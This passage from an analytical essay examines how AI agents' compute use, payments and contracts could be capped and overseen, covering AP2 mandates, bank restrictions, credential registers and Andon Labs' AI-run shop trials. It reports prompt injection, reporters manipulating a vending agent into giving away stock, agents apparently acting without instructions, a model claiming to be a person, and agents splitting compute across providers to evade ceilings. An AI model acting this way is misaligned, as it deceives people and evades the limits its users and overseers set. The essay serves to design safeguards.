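| 3 | 8,000 | $1,250 |

The limit on Osage payments had the opposite problem, because inflation made $1,000 worth less each year. A regulator could adjust a compute budget with a price index, but the right adjustment depends on the purpose of the ceiling. If a certain amount of agent work is enough to carry out a dangerous cyberattack, the budget should fall as compute prices fall. If the aim is to stop one agent from dominating the economy, its share of total capacity matters more. Epoch AI's figure is useful for that purpose, because an agent with a constant share of capacity could have done 4.6 times as much after a year.

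### Who reads the meter

A cloud provider, which rents out chips in its data centres, is the natural choice to measure compute use. It already records usage for billing, and it can refuse a job before it starts, as a bank can refuse to release money from a blocked account. But it earns more when customers use more, so it would need to face a penalty for ignoring the limit.

The provider must first know who its customer is. American banks must already follow procedures that give them a reasonable belief about each customer's true identity, and Arbel and colleagues would impose similar checks on businesses that deal with AI agents. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. Pearson also quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who compares an unregistered agent to a stateless ship. Compliant providers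 could refuse to serve such an agent.

A US rule of 19 November 2026 on remote access to chips went further. According to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre can hardly comply without knowing who its large customers are and how much computing power they use. The rule shows that a government can regulate customers' use of chips they do not own. But it depends on the customer's nationality and does not cap the total each customer may use.

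An A-corp could exceed its compute limit by renting from several providers. If it may use 1,000 chip-hours a month and rents 900 from each of five providers, each provider sees a customer within the limit, but the total is 4,500. Lending limits for national banks have the same gap, since each bank counts only its own loans. A shared register could solve this by reserving chip-hours before a job starts and releasing any that the job does not use. It could answer each request with only a yes or no, so providers would not learn what their competitors were selling.

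The same register could cover sub-agents. If the A-corp's manager lets each of seventeen copies use 50 chip-hours, it has assigned 850 of its 1,000 and has 150 left for itself. This follows the Roman rule that a sub-slave's fund counted as part of the fund above it.

Work that the A-corp buys from somebody else is harder to count. If the A-corp paid an AI company for access to a model, the cloud provider's records would show the AI company as the customer, so the AI company would have to report the usage under the A-corp's name. The A-corp could also pay a consultant for a finished market analysis without knowing how much compute the consultant used. Leaving such purchases out of the ceiling would let the agent get around it by buying answers instead of chip-hours, but including them would require every business that uses AI to work out the compute behind its products.

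Chips that an operator owns would not appear on any provider's bill. A regulator could assume that they run all the time and count 100 chips as about 73,000 chip-hours a month. Sellers would have to report their buyers, and resold chips would be hard to trace. Smaller agents would be even harder to find, because anyone with a personal computer can run the open-source OpenClaw agents that Pearson describes. Pearson also mentions stolen credentials and providers that refuse to comply. A compute ceiling would therefore work best on agents that need a large data centre, because thousands of chips and the electricity they use are hard to hide.

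## Spending limits on AI agents that handle money

A person who lets an AI agent shop can already limit what it spends. Some limits take effect before the money moves, as a blocked bank account does for a person under guardianship. Spending limits restrict the agent's authority to spend its user's money, not anyone's legal capacity, and the user normally sets the amount. They are good at stopping an overpriced purchase but do much less to restrict debts, long contracts or the total that one operator's agents can spend.

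### A $199 pair of shoes

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. It later donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample purchase in which the user wants one pair of gold trainers in a women's size 9, from one named shop, for no more than $200.

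The user approves these conditions, for example with a fingerprint, on a screen that must run on ordinary, predictable code and not on a language model. The software then signs two digital documents called mandates. The checkout mandate specifies which shoes the agent may buy and where. The payment mandate sets the $200 maximum and specifies who may receive the money. Both expire after an hour and are tied to the agent's cryptographic key, so nobody else can use them.

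The user can then leave. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop signs a description of the order. The agent signs final versions of the two mandates with the exact order and price. It sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet company, which compares the $199 with the $200 limit. If the payment is within the limit, the provider issues a token, a temporary code the shop can use to collect payment for this order. The shop checks the order against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the payment again.

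If the price had risen to $210, the credential provider would have had to return an error instead of a token, and no money would have moved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, requires predictable code to make this check even if an AI system does the rest of the company's work. A company that cannot confirm a purchase meets the conditions may also ask the user to come back and approve it in person.

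The shop therefore has signed proof of what the agent may buy and need not rely on apparent authority. The system also protects users whose agents go wrong. The AP2 documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. A tricked agent could still spend $199 on shoes the user dislikes, but it could not use this mandate to spend $2,000.

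### Adding up the payments

A maximum for each payment does not limit the total. Suppose a user lets an agent buy office supplies as often as it needs to, for up to $200 at a time. The agent could make 500 payments of $199, a total of $99,500, without exceeding the limit. AP2 has a separate budget condition that caps the total. With a budget of $1,000, the agent could make five payments of $199, but the sixth would take the total to $1,194 and fail.

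The budget in an AP2 mandate counts only the payments made under that mandate. AP2 has no rule for adding up the mandates that the same user signs for other agents or cards. This is reasonable in a system meant to protect users, who approve every mandate and can add up the amounts themselves. But the budget would not limit an operator's total spending, because the operator could sign 50 mandates of $1,000 each for 50 agents.

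The rule against using a single-purchase mandate twice is also weaker than the check on the amount. An agent must not present a second purchase under the same mandate unless it has a signed rejection of the first. The agent's own software has to follow this rule, while AP2 says only that credential providers and payment networks "may" reject duplicates. The documentation suggests having ordinary code check each purchase before using the agent's signing key, but a careless developer could leave out this check. The current specification does not cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another, so it has no equivalent of the Roman rule on sub-slaves' funds.

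A cryptocurrency wallet can enforce a spending limit without a bank or a credential provider. Some wallets are programs on a blockchain, the shared record of who owns the currency. The owner can write a rule into the program that lets an AI agent spend up to $500 a day, and the computers that maintain the blockchain will reject any payment that breaks the rule. The limit applies to everything the agent spends from the wallet, so the agent can't get around it by splitting a purchase or switching shops.

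A crypto wallet normally receives only an amount and an address, so its spending limit cannot distinguish a purchase of shoes from a ransom payment. The owner can restrict the agent to approved addresses, but that prevents it from shopping around. Blockchain payments are also generally final, so a bank cannot reverse a mistake. If the agent gets hold of the owner's key, it can usually change the limit.

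| Limit | What it adds up | How an operator could exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 maximum amount | Nothing, since it tests each payment alone | Make more payments |
| AP2 budget | Payments under one mandate | Sign more mandates |
| Wallet's daily limit | The agent's spending from that wallet in a day | Open more wallets |

### Contracts that move no money

Suppose the furniture manufacturer gives its timber agent an AP2 mandate with a maximum of $10,000 per payment and a budget of $100,000. The agent signs the contract for 24 monthly deliveries at $6,000 each. Signing moves no money, so neither limit applies. The first 16 payments, totaling $96,000, go through. The 17th, more than a year after the agent signed, fails because it would take the total to $102,000. If the sawmill can enforce the contract, the manufacturer still owes $48,000.

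Credit from suppliers causes the same problem. An agent that orders from ten suppliers on 30-day terms can run up ten debts before the first payment is due. The Osage payment limit of 1921 failed this way when merchants sold on credit. Credit cards are easier to control because AP2 counts the full price at purchase, even though the user pays the card company later.

A mandate could in principle cover signatures as well as payments. AP2 lets developers add new conditions, and its documentation says its method of authorising agents could apply more generally in the future. The sawmill could then refuse to sign unless the agent showed permission to commit $144,000. Other sellers would have to do the same, and somebody would have to keep the running total, as Andrew Katz's register for software agents would have done.

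### What the bank sees

When an agent spends a user's money, the bank may not know what the user wanted. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a discussion of this problem at a banking conference in November. Suppose a user gives an agent a card number and tells it to spend up to $200 on trainers, and the agent buys boots for $450. The bank sees a $450 payment to a shoe shop that looks just like a purchase by the user.

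AP2 would help if the payment network passed the payment mandate to the bank, because the bank could then see the $200 maximum. But to protect the user's privacy, AP2 normally sends details of the goods only to the shop, so if the agent bought the wrong trainers for $199, the bank would see a valid payment. In a dispute, someone could match the shop's records with the bank's using a code that appears in both, but AP2 does not yet provide an automatic way to retrieve the shop's records.

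AP2 also leaves open who bears the loss. PayPal says a real-world party, such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer, should be accountable, not the agent. A New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS would put losses on AI providers when their software exceeds its instructions. An advantage of this approach is that the company that can improve the software pays for its mistakes. Providers would probably reply that many instructions are vague, though a signed mandate would settle some of those disputes.

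Under existing American law, liability for a payment made by someone else depends largely on the payment method. A credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, but a purchase does not count as unauthorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. Credit card holders can also refuse to pay in some disputes about the goods. For debit cards and bank transfers, a customer who gives someone else access to an account is generally liable for whatever that person does with it, even against instructions, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. Legislators wrote these rules for people, and how they apply to software is unsettled. A user who gives an AI agent a bank password could well bear the whole loss if the agent misuses the account.

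### The banks' restrictions

Some AI agents already log in to bank accounts with customers' passwords. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that Morgan Stanley had begun to block third-party agents from its platforms, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting them. Customers had usually given these agents permission, but most banks require customers to log in themselves. Some banks had also seen agents contact call centres or apparently act without instructions from the customer.

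Most of this comes from people Mills does not name. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. One bank executive said it was hard to tell one agent from another, or an authorised agent from one that had broken in. A bank that cannot tell agents apart cannot enforce a customer's $200 limit, so blocking all third-party agents is a crude but understandable response.

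Most of the banks either allow read-only access or are moving towards it. An agent with this access can see the customer's balance and transactions but cannot move money, so its spending limit is zero. Read-only access is enough for an agent that prepares a household budget. An agent that buys groceries needs more, but giving it a password may expose the whole account. An AP2 token for a $199 purchase limits that exposure to $199.

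### A vending machine and a shop

Spending limits also matter in trials that let AI agents run small businesses. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, in a trial called Project Vend. The agent chose the stock and set the prices. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800, partly because it sold metal cubes at a loss. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also describes the model's "identity crisis", when it claimed to be a person.

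In a later trial, an agent ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people there quickly manipulated it. Reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A limit on payments could not have prevented this, because the agent lost the stock by charging nothing for it. An agent that can sell property needs a limit on what it gives away as well as on what it buys.

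In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that the AI agent Luna manages. The company's founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. They gave Luna, which runs on Claude, a company credit card, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs' businesses generally have a lead agent that acts as chief executive and sub-agents that handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff, so their wages do not depend on Luna's success.

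KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the AI agent Luna made large unnecessary orders. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) lists two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and a great many candles. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales were far below what the shop was paying to run the AI model, according to an SFGate article quoted by Slashdot. Rent may have contributed more to the drop than Luna's choice of stock. If the rent came out of the same fund, five months of it would account for $37,500 of the $40,000.

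The lease was also a much larger commitment than anything Luna bought. It costs $270,000 over three years, nearly three times the $100,000 starting fund. Luna's budget did not limit the lease because the founders signed it themselves. The starting fund did not cap the shop's size either, since Luna could have reinvested any profits.

Accounts differ on how much freedom Luna had. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, says that Luna made most daily decisions without human input and consulted "the Board" when it lacked a tool or was unsure about strategy. In one week, Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, and made deals to sell art on consignment. A shop normally pays a consignment artist only after selling the work, so a check on payments would miss the agreement.

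SFGate's reporter, by contrast, wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store." Both descriptions could be accurate if people rarely refused what Luna proposed, in which case their approval did little to limit Luna.

Mona, the AI agent in charge of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, had similar trouble with stock. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to the company's account, quoted in *5th May 2026* (Willison, 2026). It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in. A limit on supplier payments alone would not have covered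 this cost, so an agent's budget should include the compute it uses.

These agents mostly wasted money they had permission to spend. Their budgets limited the founders' losses, but a maximum of $200 per order would not have stopped Mona from buying eggs that the café could not cook. The trials are also poor evidence about agents that accumulate wealth, since none of these businesses made enough money to test a limit on holdings. More tests may follow, as Andon Labs opened a waiting list in September for Pion, an agent that can run other people's organisations and use their bank accounts.

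### Agents without current authority

An AP2 mandate can show that a user approved a purchase, but the user may not be the only person responsible for what the agent does. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each AI agent to at least one identified person or company. The limits on an agent's authority would be set out in legal documents that software can also read. The software would check each act against those limits and the law in force at that moment.

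Suppose the manufacturer registers its timber agent with authority to sign contracts of up to $100,000 until 31 December. The sawmill's software can then reject the $144,000 contract for exceeding the limit, as it could with an A-corp's published limits. It also rejects every contract from 1 January unless the manufacturer has renewed the agent's authority. If the manufacturer withdraws that authority in June, the software rejects the agent's contracts from then on. Blycha and colleagues call this kind of withdrawal a "legal kill switch".

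Withdrawing authority works only if someone acts and the sawmill checks an up-to-date record, but a credential can expire without either. If an agent's credential lasts an hour and its operator dies, the agent can keep signing contracts for at most another hour, unless it can renew the credential itself. This would help with the ownerless agent that Leibo and colleagues imagine. But agents would have to renew their credentials constantly, so a failure at the register could stop all of them from trading. As a compromise, AP2 recommends that each of its mandates last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task.

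Any such scheme depends on sellers refusing agents that lack a valid credential. If 95 of 100 timber suppliers refuse them, an unregistered agent can still buy from the other five, which gain business by not checking. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as a limit of their proposal, and testing it in practice as an open question. They also discuss requiring registration to take part in the economy, but this would give the five suppliers a reason to check only if the government punished those that didn't.

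Refusal would work better for services with few suppliers, such as large data centres. It still wouldn't stop an agent that uses a person's password, because a seller that thinks the buyer is human will not ask for an agent's credential. The American banks already have this problem, but they may be the best place to start, since executives told Mills that customers will want to use AI agents and that banks need a middle way. A bank could keep blocking agents that log in as customers and admit those with a current credential and a spending limit the bank can check.
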